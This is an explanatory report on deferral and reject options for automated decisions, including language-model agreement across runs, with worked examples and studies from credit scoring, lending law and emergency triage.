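The procedure uses the confidence score only to rank cases, so the score doesn't have to be a probability. Agreement across runs can therefore serve as the score, but if it ranks cases poorly, fewer can be accepted. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a score from a single pass through the network with the variance across repeated passes, each with different parts of the network randomly switched off. On ImageNet, a large image collection, when 60% of images were accepted, the error rate among them was 10% with the single-pass score and over 20% with the variance score.

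When a model repeats the same error across runs, even the strictest agreement threshold can miss the target error rate. In the table of 1,000 files, the unanimous files have the lowest error rate, at 5% (30 errors in 600 files). Even with the threshold fixed in advance, that result supports an upper bound of only about 7% on the true error rate.

The guarantee covers the average error rate over accepted cases, not the chance of error for a particular applicant. The 95% means that if many lenders each drew their own labelled sample and followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would end up with a true error rate above their bound. The labelled files also have to be independent draws from the same population as future files, so ten runs of one file count as a single case. A new branch, a new version of the model or a different temperature would void the guarantee.

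### The conformal version

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), the system decides a case only if the set contains exactly one answer. The method needs a score for how strange a case would look if a given answer were right. A lender that runs its model several times on each file could use the share of runs that gave a different answer. For a file with seven approvals and three refusals, "approve" would score 0.3 and "refuse" 0.7.

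For each possible answer, the program calculates the share of labelled files whose right answer is at least as strange as this one, counting the new file as one of them. It keeps the answer if this share is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$. The right answer is then among the kept answers with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Suppose the program compares each new file with the 1,000 in the table, and the only verdicts are approval and refusal. When a new file gets ten approvals, "refuse" has a strangeness of 1. Only the 30 files with unanimous wrong answers are that strange, so the share is 31/1,001, or 3.1%. Because 3.1% is below the 5% $\varepsilon$, the program drops "refuse" and the system approves the loan. For a nine-to-one split, the minority answer's share is 4.9%, so the program drops it too. For an eight-to-two split, the share is 6.9%, so both answers stay in the set and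 the file goes to an officer.

The 5% applies to all files, including deferred ones. A set with both answers always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. The error rate among accepted cases is therefore

$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one answer})}$$

In the example, no sets are empty and 75% of files have one answer, so the formula gives 0.05/0.75 = 6.7%. The table shows 48 errors in 750 files, or 6.4%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used several formulas for this rate and failed to correct it for a fixed set of labelled files.

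That correction can be expensive. Without it, the guarantee averages over all the labelled samples the lender might have drawn. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ about the sample it actually has, the lender must run the method at a stricter level:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2h}}$$

where $h$ is the number of labelled files used for calibration. With 1,000 files and $\delta$ at 5%, a level of 5% becomes 1.1%. At that level the program would keep both answers for every file, because even a unanimous verdict leaves 3.1% for the opposite answer. The 30 repeated errors would then send every file to an officer.

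The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new files is equally likely. A gradual change in applicants violates this assumption. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to approvals and refusals, though it can for groups the lender can identify in advance, such as men and women, if each group has its own calibration files.

### Unclear cases and unfamiliar ones

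Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat a set with two answers as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection, the same two types that Hendrickx and colleagues define in their survey. A system declines for ambiguity when it can't recover the right answer from the information it has, for example because a payslip is missing or because applicants with identical files sometimes repay and sometimes default. It declines for novelty when the case is too unlike the training data, as a foreign pension may be if the model has seen few of them.

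The spread of repeated runs mainly detects ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues describe variance among several predictions as a sign of it. An unfamiliar file may also make runs disagree, but it may not, because the model can apply the same unsuitable rule every time. The conformal example can miss unfamiliar files too. With two possible verdicts, at least one always receives half or more of the runs, so its strangeness never exceeds 0.5. The set could be empty only if $\varepsilon$ were well above 10%.

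To detect novelty, a system has to compare the new case with earlier ones. Hendrickx and colleagues describe separate programs that do this by measuring how far a case lies from the training data before the model makes a prediction. A lender that uses a hosted language model can't see the model's training data, but it can compare each new file with the labelled files it used to set its deferral threshold. If none of the labelled files has a similar source of income, the measured error rates may not apply. The lender can defer a file if either the runs disagree or the file is unfamiliar. It should also include some unusual files in the test to check whether the comparison catches them.

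The survey also mentions that a single model can be used to find novel cases by altering the input slightly and measuring the entropy of the predictions. The evidence for this method comes mostly from image classifiers. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be rewording the file between runs.

### Will the person do better?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, but a reviewer may be good at some cases and poor at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. A system with an ordinary reject option would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They prove that their alternative, learning to defer, reduces to the ordinary reject option when the reviewer is equally accurate on every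 case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when only errors matter. The system should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the expert's time also has a cost, the expert must be better by enough to cover it:

$$p_{\text{model}}(x) - p_{\text{expert}}(x) > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

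where the two probabilities are the chances of error on case $x$. The invented figures below use a review cost of one-tenth of an error.

| Type of file | Model's error rate | Officer's error rate | Difference | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried applicant | 5% | 4% | 1 point | Model |
| Self-employed applicant | 25% | 20% | 5 points | Model |
| Foreign pension | 30% | 8% | 22 points | Officer |

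The officer also finds the self-employed applicants' files hard, so reviewing them improves decisions too little to justify the cost. A lender that assumed a 4% error rate for every review would still send those files to the officer, since 25% is above the limit of 14%.

The most obvious method is to estimate the chance of error separately for the model and the expert, then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is simple. If engineers first train the model on all cases, it may fit the cases it keeps less well because it is also fitted to cases that will go to the expert. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets engineers fit the model to the cases it will keep. A lender using a hosted language model usually can't retrain it this way, so it can train only the deferral rule, using officers' decisions on old files with known right answers. *Consistent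 Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later methods for several experts, and one that controls how the workload is distributed.

These studies develop the theory more than they test it on real reviewers. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain, so they simulated three kinds of reviewer: one accurate, one strongly biased, and one less accurate than the model overall and inconsistent across groups. They report that deferral improved accuracy, fairness or both, even with the flawed reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels for small images but simulated their experts for chest X-rays. Neither study measured how often professionals err on the cases a system sends them.

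That rate matters because deferred files are the hardest ones. An officer who errs on 4% of all files might err on 15% of those where the model's runs disagree. The limit would then be 25% instead of 14%, and the system in the table of 1,000 files should also decide files with agreement of 0.8. The lender can measure the rate by having officers decide a sample of old deferred files.

If officers can review only 150 of every 1,000 files, the lender should send them the 150 whose decisions are most likely to be wrong, which in the table are those with agreement of 0.7 or less. Files at 0.8 would go through automatically, although 20% of those decisions are wrong and the files would be worth reviewing at the stated cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* starts from limits on how many cases the system may decline, so it doesn't require a figure for each kind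 of error. A fixed threshold alone doesn't control the workload, since a week of difficult applications would produce more deferrals than the officers can handle.

In the framework of Madras and colleagues, the reviewer decides independently once the system defers. In practice, an officer may see the model's verdict and a note that 70% of runs agreed. Officers who are swayed by that verdict will repeat some of the model's errors, so their error rate on old files reviewed without it will be too low an estimate of their error rate on deferred files. To measure this effect, the lender could show the verdict and the agreement score for a random half of the deferred files and compare the officers' error rates between the two halves.

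### Deferral can widen gaps between groups

Deferral usually lowers the average error rate, but the benefit may go mostly to groups that the model already handles well. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests this on five image and text datasets in which the model could exploit a misleading association. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss the condition in patients without one, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

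Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models declined more cases, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, that group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases. On three other datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half the cases, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. The results were similar when the confidence score came from repeated passes with parts of the network randomly switched off.

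The cause is a large number of confident errors in the worst group, and a language model that repeats the same errors across runs would have the same effect. In the invented example below, the system processes 1,000 loan files and sends a file to a person when the runs split evenly. Group A has 40 confident errors and group B has 60.

| | Group A | Group B | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
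| Error rate if the system decides everything | 15% | 45% | 21% |
| Files decided after deferral | 640 | 140 | 780 |
| Error rate after deferral | 6% | 43% | 13% |

The overall error rate falls by more than a third, but group B's rate barely improves, so it goes from three times group A's rate to about seven times.

Jones and colleagues recommend making the model equally accurate across groups before adding a reject option. In models they trained to do well on the worst-performing group, declining cases improved accuracy for every group. This method requires knowing each training example's group, and a lender can't retrain a hosted model this way. The lender can instead measure error rates by group at each level of agreement and defer more of group B's files to officers. But Madras and colleagues note that if the officers are biased against group B, sending them more of its files could make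 the outcome less fair.

Estimating a separate error rate for each group also requires more data. If a group makes up a fifth of applicants and the system decides 70% of that group's files, the lender needs about 2,100 randomly drawn files to get 299 that are from the group and were decided by the system.

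## What does credit scoring show about declining to decide?

Lenders often use two cut-offs on a credit score, which is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay. The system approves applicants above the upper cut-off, refuses those below the lower one, and refers everyone in between to a loan officer. A lender can set both cut-offs based on the money it expects to make or lose.

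### Setting two cut-offs from profit and loss

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 600, a default loses 4,000 and a review costs 60. The officer approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default. These figures are invented. If $p$ is an applicant's chance of default, the expected profits are

$$\text{approve: } 600(1-p) - 4000p = 600 - 4600p$$
$$\text{refer: } 0.9 \times 600(1-p) - 0.4 \times 4000p - 60 = 480 - 2140p$$
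$$\text{refuse: } 0$$

The lender does best by approving the loan when $p$ is below 4.9%, refusing it when $p$ is above 22.4%, and referring the file to an officer in between. Without an officer, the lender would have a single cut-off at 13%, where an approved loan breaks even.

The calculation extends Chow's rule to an officer who makes both kinds of mistake, and the width of the middle band depends on how well the officer distinguishes applicants who would repay from those who would default. If the officer approved 90% of both groups, the review would add cost but no information. The band would disappear, and the lender would do better to decide every file automatically.

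Whether a file falls in the band depends on how close its estimated risk is to the break-even point, which has little to do with the spread across runs. If ten runs of a language model all put an applicant's risk at 13%, the spread is zero, but the file belongs in the middle of the band. If another applicant's ten estimates range from 30% to 60%, the spread is wide, but every estimate is high enough to justify refusal. Spread gives the lender an additional reason to refer a file when the estimates fall on different sides of a cut-off.

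### Rejected cases, rejected applicants and reject inference

A system uses its reject option when it declines to decide a file. A rejected applicant is someone the lender has refused a loan, so the system or an officer did decide. Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Lenders need such estimates because they see repayment only on the loans they grant. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting bias. A lender trains its scoring model on people who passed an earlier screening, then uses it to score every applicant.

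The same bias affects any error rate that a lender uses to set a deferral threshold. Suppose all ten runs favour approval on 600 old files. The lender granted 500 of those loans and 25 borrowers defaulted, an error rate of 5%. If 30 of the 100 applicants it refused would also have defaulted, the true error rate is 55/600, or 9.2%.

By contrast, the measured error rate for the model's refusals is probably too high. The lender can check a refusal only if it granted the loan despite the features that led the model to refuse it. Those applicants had passed the lender's own screening, so they probably repaid more often than other applicants the model would refuse. A lender that trusts both error rates will automate too many approvals and too few refusals.

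Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample with known outcomes for the kinds of applicants the lender would normally refuse, as well as those it would accept. They trained versions of a scoring model with different settings and ranked them by AUROC, once on accepted applicants and once on this unbiased sample. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so the version that looked best on accepted applicants was no more likely than the others to be best on the full population. The versions all used the same algorithm, so the real differences between them may have been small.

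The crudest form of reject inference assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Other methods fill in the missing outcomes using the applicant's repayment record on a different loan or the existing model's predictions. In self-learning, the model labels the refused applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, trains on those labels and repeats the process, which can spread its early mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit this by excluding the refused applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, and by using a simpler model for labelling than for the final score. They report better results than with ordinary self-learning, but note that earlier studies found little evidence that reject inference improves scoring models.

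A lender testing a language model should not fill in missing repayment outcomes with the model's own unanimous verdicts, because every repeated error would count as a right answer. The most reliable way to learn these outcomes is to lend to a random sample of applicants the lender would normally refuse, but this is expensive. With the profits and losses above, 100 loans to people with a 30% chance of default would lose about 78,000.

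### Would a different training sample change the verdict?

A lender usually trains one scoring model and applies it to everybody. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested how far each person's result depended on which past cases happened to be in the training data. They drew 101 random samples from the same training records, trained a model on each, and had all 101 models classify the same new cases. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models refuse an applicant and $B_1$ approve, the score is

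$$\text{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

This is pairwise agreement, calculated across models instead of runs. It is 1 when all the models agree and 0.495 when they split 51 to 50. Cooper and colleagues call it "self-consistency", the name Wang and colleagues had given to majority voting over repeated runs of one model.

Cooper and colleagues' system declines to decide any case with an agreement score below 0.75. With 101 models, a split of 87 to 14 scores 0.759 and passes, while 86 to 15 scores 0.745 and fails, so about 86% of the models have to agree. With only ten votes, nine would have to match. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.75 as an illustration and say the right value depends on the task.

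The table shows results, in per cent, on three sets of credit data. The New York set has 244,107 mortgage applications from 2017, the Taiwanese set has 30,000 credit-card customers, and the German set has 690 borrowers. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors, a decision tree applies a series of tests, and a random forest combines many trees.

| Data and groups | Type of model | Error of a single model | Share declined | Error on decided cases |
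|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, non-white / white | Logistic regression | 19.7 / 16.9 | 2.0 / 1.9 | 19.1 / 16.2 |
| | Random forest | 20.7 / 17.4 | 35.6 / 29.3 | 7.3 / 6.0 |
| | Decision tree | 22.7 / 19.6 | 47.1 / 40.9 | 3.9 / 3.2 |
| Taiwan, women / men | Logistic regression | 17.8 / 20.9 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 17.0 / 20.1 |
| | Random forest | 20.5 / 23.3 | 24.0 / 28.1 | 12.0 / 13.9 |
| | Decision tree | 26.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 59.9 | 9.6 / 11.2 |
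| Germany, women / men | Logistic regression | 23.3 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 21.2 | 22.8 / 18.2 |
| | Decision tree | 33.0 / 31.9 | 65.2 / 65.2 | 9.8 / 9.5 |

Declining to decide removed most of the decision trees' errors but left 41% to 65% of cases undecided. It had almost no effect for logistic regression on the New York and Taiwanese data. The 101 New York models agreed on 98% of applications but were wrong on 16% to 19% of those. About 95% of the errors on non-white applicants remained after the system had declined every case it could. These errors correspond to the ones a model repeats across runs, because the retrained models learned the same wrong rule from every sample.

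Letting the system decline to decide also reduced how many applicants it refused. In New York, a single decision tree refused 28% of non-white and 22% of white applicants. With the option to decline, the system refused only about 4% of all non-white applicants and 2% of all white applicants. On the German data, the trees approved at least 97% of the applicants they decided on. Most of the applicants a single tree would have refused therefore went to a person, and nearly all the automatic decisions were approvals.

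### What happens to the declined cases?

Cooper and colleagues report an error rate for declined cases on only one dataset, which uses census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Random forests were wrong on nearly 40% of the declined cases, against 8% of the decided ones. About 60% of the withheld predictions would therefore have been right.

The New York mortgage figures allow a rough estimate of a single model's error rate on the declined cases. A single random forest made 20.7 errors per 100 non-white applicants. At least 4.7 of those errors (64.4% × 7.3%) were in cases the system went on to decide. That leaves at most 16 errors among the 35.6 declined cases, a rate of no more than 45%. An officer could easily do better than that, but the study included no human reviewers.

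A variant of the method left far fewer cases undecided. It compared 101 majority votes, each taken over a group of models, instead of 101 single models, so voting settled some of the disagreement before the system measured it. With random forests in New York, the share of cases left undecided fell to 9.6% for non-white applicants and 7.8% for white applicants, but the error rates on decided cases rose to 14.9% and 12.2%.

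Repeated runs of a language model would behave the same way. If a model approves a file in 70% of single runs, a majority vote over eleven runs will approve it 92% of the time. A lender will therefore find much higher agreement between majority votes than between single runs, for the same file and model.

Random forests declined to decide more often for some groups than for others. In New York, they declined to decide on 36% of non-white applicants and 29% of white ones. In Texas, they declined to decide on 32% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 26% of others. Among the decided cases in New York, the gap in error rates between non-white and white applicants narrowed from 3.3 percentage points to 1.3, but the error rate for non-white applicants was still about a fifth higher than for white applicants, as before.

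Cooper and colleagues describe such unequal rates as uncommon across their datasets, and argue that declining to decide for one group more often may be better than giving it less accurate and more arbitrary decisions. That depends on how the referred applications are handled. If loan officers take weeks to review a file, the group with more referrals waits longer for its loans.

### What counts as a right answer in the mortgage data?

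The mortgage records show what the lender decided, not whether the borrower repaid. Cooper and colleagues counted loans granted and applications approved as positive outcomes, and denials and files closed as incomplete as negative ones. An error rate of 6% therefore means the system failed to reproduce the lender's action on 6% of the files. If the lender had wrongly refused a group of reliable borrowers, a model that also refused them would be scored as correct.

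Using lenders' decisions avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because every completed application has a decision. Testing a language model against officers' past decisions has the same advantage and weakness. The Taiwanese records show defaults, but only for people who already had a credit card.

The results apply to repeated runs only by analogy. Variance across retrained models shows whether a decision depends on the particular borrowers in the training data, which repeated runs with fixed weights cannot show.

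A lender that puts past files into the prompt as examples could draw a different set for each run. That would test whether the decision depends on those examples, but not whether it depends on the model's training data.

### A steady score from a thin file

Even retraining may not reveal that a file contains too little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records covering 50 million people to study how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicted default. Because no one can observe whether refused mortgage applicants would have repaid, the researchers looked at whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

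The score's AUROC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. In a separate model of mortgage lending, the standard deviation of the score's random error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants.

The gap came mostly from the data. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave the disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither change narrowed the gap much. Credit files with few loans, a short history or only one kind of account explained about half of it, and files with no past defaults explained much of the rest.

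"Noise" here means the distance between a person's score and their true risk, not variation in the score from one calculation to the next. Suppose an applicant's whole credit history is one store card that she has paid on time for six months. The scoring formula gives her the same score every time, and a language model may give the same verdict in ten out of ten runs.

Retraining the model on different samples might not reveal that an applicant's file has too little data, if every version assigns her the average risk of people with thin files. A lender can refer any file with too few accounts or years of history to a loan officer, even when the runs agree. The officer can then ask for rent receipts or bank statements, which may show that she is a safer borrower than that average.

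Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the score equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. Refusing a loan to someone with a thin file can also keep the file thin, because the person loses a chance to build a repayment record.

### Language models on financial tasks

Research on language models in finance has often focused on whether they give the same output when run again on the same input. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 480 times in total, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature. The models answered questions about three American banks' annual reports, wrote short messages to clients, and turned questions into database queries.

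At a temperature of zero, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, produced identical text in all 16 runs of every task. On the questions about annual reports, consistency fell to 75% for Llama 3.3 70B and 56% for Mistral Medium. GPT-OSS-120B's consistency was only 12.5% on all three tasks. At a temperature of 0.2, the database queries stayed identical for every model except GPT-OSS-120B, while all five models varied in their answers about the annual reports.

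The evidence does not support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that lenders should use models with 7 to 8 billion weights for credit decisions. Their main test counted two answers as different if a single character differed, so a model could reach the same verdict every time and still score badly. They tested no loan decisions and, as they acknowledge, measured repeatability rather than correctness. Their claim about size also depends heavily on one large model. The way a provider serves a model can also cause variation at temperature zero. A later study by one of the two researchers put Granite-3-8B in its most consistent group when the model ran locally, but in a less consistent group when it ran on a cloud service.

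That later study, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), did measure accuracy. It gave seven models tools for looking up information and ran them on three sets of 50 cases at a temperature of zero, for 4,705 runs in total. The models had to handle suspicious transactions, check proposed trades against investment limits, and deal with errors in financial data. Each task had three possible verdicts.

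The table compares two of the models with a rule that ignores the case and always gives the answer that is most often correct. The first figure is the share of cases that received the same decision in every run, and the second is the accuracy of the majority answer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious transactions | 100% / 38% | 72% / 69% | 100% / 50% |
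| Proposed trades | 100% / 20% | 78% / 40% | 100% / 50% |
| Data errors | 94% / 42% | 64% / 24% | 100% / 60% |

Qwen2.5-7B was consistent largely because it tended to give the same verdict regardless of the case. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the transactions and "modify" for 82% of the trades, although "modify" was right for only 7 of the 50 trades. The fixed answer would have been more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks, and more accurate than every model in the study on the data errors. Not every small model was consistent. GPT-OSS-20B gave the same decision in every run on only 62% to 86% of cases.

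A lender can check for this by looking at how much verdicts vary across files as well as within each file. Khatchadourian measured the entropy of each model's verdicts over all the suspicious transactions, as a share of the maximum. It was 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.5. A low figure would be reasonable if nearly all the transactions deserved the same verdict, but these did not.

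Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31). The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Because the correlation compares whole models and tasks, it shows that a lender should not choose a model for its consistency alone. A deferral threshold depends on whether a single model is more often right in cases where its runs agree more, which this correlation doesn't measure.

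Khatchadourian argues that regulated firms should require consistency before they consider accuracy, because an examiner may ask them to reproduce past decisions. Even if each decision has a 95% chance of coming out the same when repeated, the chance that 20 decisions all do so is only 36%. But this level of consistency would not make a model with 20% accuracy useful, and a firm can document a past decision without reproducing it by keeping a full record of the original run.

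None of these tasks involved lending to a person. Han's constructed financial cases come closer because they include credit approvals, but the applicants are invented, so there are no repayments or defaults to check the decisions against. To test agreement as a confidence signal for lending, a researcher would need repeated runs on real applications with known repayment outcomes, ideally including some loans to people the lender would normally refuse.

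### What lenders owe a refused applicant

Two runs can reach the same verdict in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same decision in every run on 72% of the suspicious transactions, but it used the same tools with the same inputs in every run on only 44%. Ten runs on a loan application could likewise all refuse it, six for low income and four for a short credit history. Agreement on the verdict would be 1.0, but the runs would disagree on the reason, which the lender has to give the applicant.

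In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Regulation B does not give applicants a general right to have a person review the decision.

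European law provides for human review of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender may therefore still be subject to Article 22 even if it adds an officer who nearly always follows the score.

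The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and effective human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of these laws sets a number of runs or a minimum level of agreement. A refusal is not unlawful just because a second run on the same file approves the loan, but the second result weakens the lender's explanation, since the same facts also led to an approval. The reasons in the refusal letter should come from the runs the lender used to decide, because a later run may produce a plausible explanation that played no part in the decision.

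The lender can prepare for such disputes by fixing the number of runs in advance, storing every answer with its reasons, and sending a file to an officer if the runs disagree on whether to refuse. Running the model again after a complaint would not count as human intervention under Article 22. The applicant needs a person who can examine the file, hear the applicant and change the decision.

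## What does clinical triage show about when to defer?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A loan applicant can usually wait a few days while an officer reads the file, but a patient may get worse while waiting for a nurse, so a triage system that defers a case must also specify what happens to the patient in the meantime. Because urgency is an ordered scale, a wrong answer can be too urgent or not urgent enough, by one level or by several.

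### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is the most urgent, so the numbers run in the opposite direction to the hospital's scale in the earlier examples. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, set out the procedure as four questions:

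1. Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the patient confused, in severe pain or distress, or at high risk of getting worse quickly? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are any vital signs in the danger zone, such as an adult's heart rate above 100? If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

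The man with sudden pain in his side could be level 2 or level 3. A nurse who considers his pain severe will stop at the second question and give him level 2. A nurse who does not will expect him to need a blood test and a scan, and will give him level 3 if his vital signs are normal.

Under-triage, which means giving a patient too low an urgency, can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that over-triage, which means giving too high an urgency, takes staff and beds from sicker patients and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. A hospital may accept several unnecessary emergency visits to avoid one missed emergency, but not an unlimited number.

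### How often nurses disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between nurses with kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. A weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV* (Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2013), two nurses in a Danish emergency department independently assessed the same 146 patients at the same time, using another five-level scale. Their kappa was 0.60. For the ESI, *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between nurses and a physician. It also describes a 1998 study in Boston in which nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients and adjacent levels for another 22%.

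Given these figures, what a test counts as a model's error may be a decision that a competent nurse would make. Suppose a test treats one nurse's triage levels as correct, and a model always chooses the level a second competent nurse would. If the two nurses match on 77% of patients, the model's error rate is 23%. All ten of its runs would agree on each of those decisions, so they would look like repeated errors even though the second nurse would have decided the same way.

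In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested the same plain prompt on three datasets whose reference answers vary in quality. The weighted kappa was 0.92 on teaching cases from the ESI handbook, 0.60 on Korean hospital records that three experts had relabelled, and 0.56 on American records labelled with the level the nurse originally assigned. Less reliable labels may explain part of the drop, but the handbook cases also contained the most information about each patient.

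Real patients are harder than teaching cases for newer models too. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' triage levels with those physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models matched the physician's level 61.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.47.

### Fifty telephone cases, ten runs each

Telephone triage nurses have to judge urgency without examining the caller. Janiszewski and colleagues built a system, ALLMTS, that makes gpt-5.2 follow the written guidelines these nurses use. The model uses the notes from the call to choose one of 314 guidelines and answer its yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then returns the level of care attached to the most urgent question answered "yes".

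The table compares ALLMTS with three simpler ways of using the same model: asking it directly, letting it search the web, and pasting the chosen guideline into the prompt. The test used 566 written scenarios with 14 possible recommendations, from calling an ambulance to home care.

| Method | Accuracy | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
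| Guideline in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

They then ran each method ten times on 50 of the scenarios, using five broader levels of urgency. The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which the ten runs did not all agree.

| Method | Average accuracy | Flip rate | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Error rate when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 66% | 20% | 28 | 12 | 30% |
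| Web search | 71% | 26% | 28 | 9 | 24% |
| Guideline in the prompt | 92% | 12% | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| ALLMTS | 97% | 6% | 47 | 0 | 0% |

Passing every disputed case from the plain model to a nurse would defer a fifth of cases but lower the error rate only from 34% to 30%. Janiszewski and colleagues conclude that the errors were systematic rather than sampling noise, because the plain model kept choosing the same wrong level, usually one that was too urgent. With the guideline in the prompt, the same rule would defer only 12% of cases and lower the error rate from 8% to 2%. All four methods used the same model, so the value of agreement depended on the information it was given. The sample is small, so although ALLMTS made no errors in 47 unanimous cases, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 6%.

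The test also favoured ALLMTS. The organisation that owns the guidelines wrote each scenario to test one guideline question, using a language model for the first drafts, so the notes tend to contain the details needed to answer the guideline questions. The researchers' company developed the system in partnership with that organisation. A panel of five expert nurses chose the reference answer 94.4% of the time on the 50 scenarios, but the panel had also helped to validate them.

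ALLMTS did much worse on scenarios from elsewhere, with an accuracy of 41% on one set of 43 cases and 58% on another set of 37. Clinical experts said these scenarios lacked details that a nurse would have asked about. In the set of 43, more than half of the errors were cases where the system could not answer "yes" to any question and so gave no recommendation. A telephone service could pass those cases to a nurse. In the set of 37, most errors were definite recommendations at the wrong level.

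ALLMTS treats any symptom the notes don't mention as absent. If nobody asked the man with pain in his side whether he has a fever, every run will proceed as though he has none. The runs may then all agree on a level that one more question would have changed. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown and then question the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

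### A consistent prompt can be a poor one

*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) is an older, large-scale study that separates variation across repeated runs from variation across prompts. In September 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of 391 simulated disaster victims and asked it to assign each one a colour: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk, or black for those unlikely to survive. Five physicians wrote nine prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on each victim.

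All ten runs agreed for 49.3% of prompt-victim combinations. Only 27 of the 391 victims received the same colour in every run of every prompt. Overall accuracy was 63.9%, with 32.9% over-triage and 3.1% under-triage. Despite the low overall rate of under-triage, GPT-4 gave too low a priority to 19.1% of the victims who needed immediate treatment, which is a serious problem.

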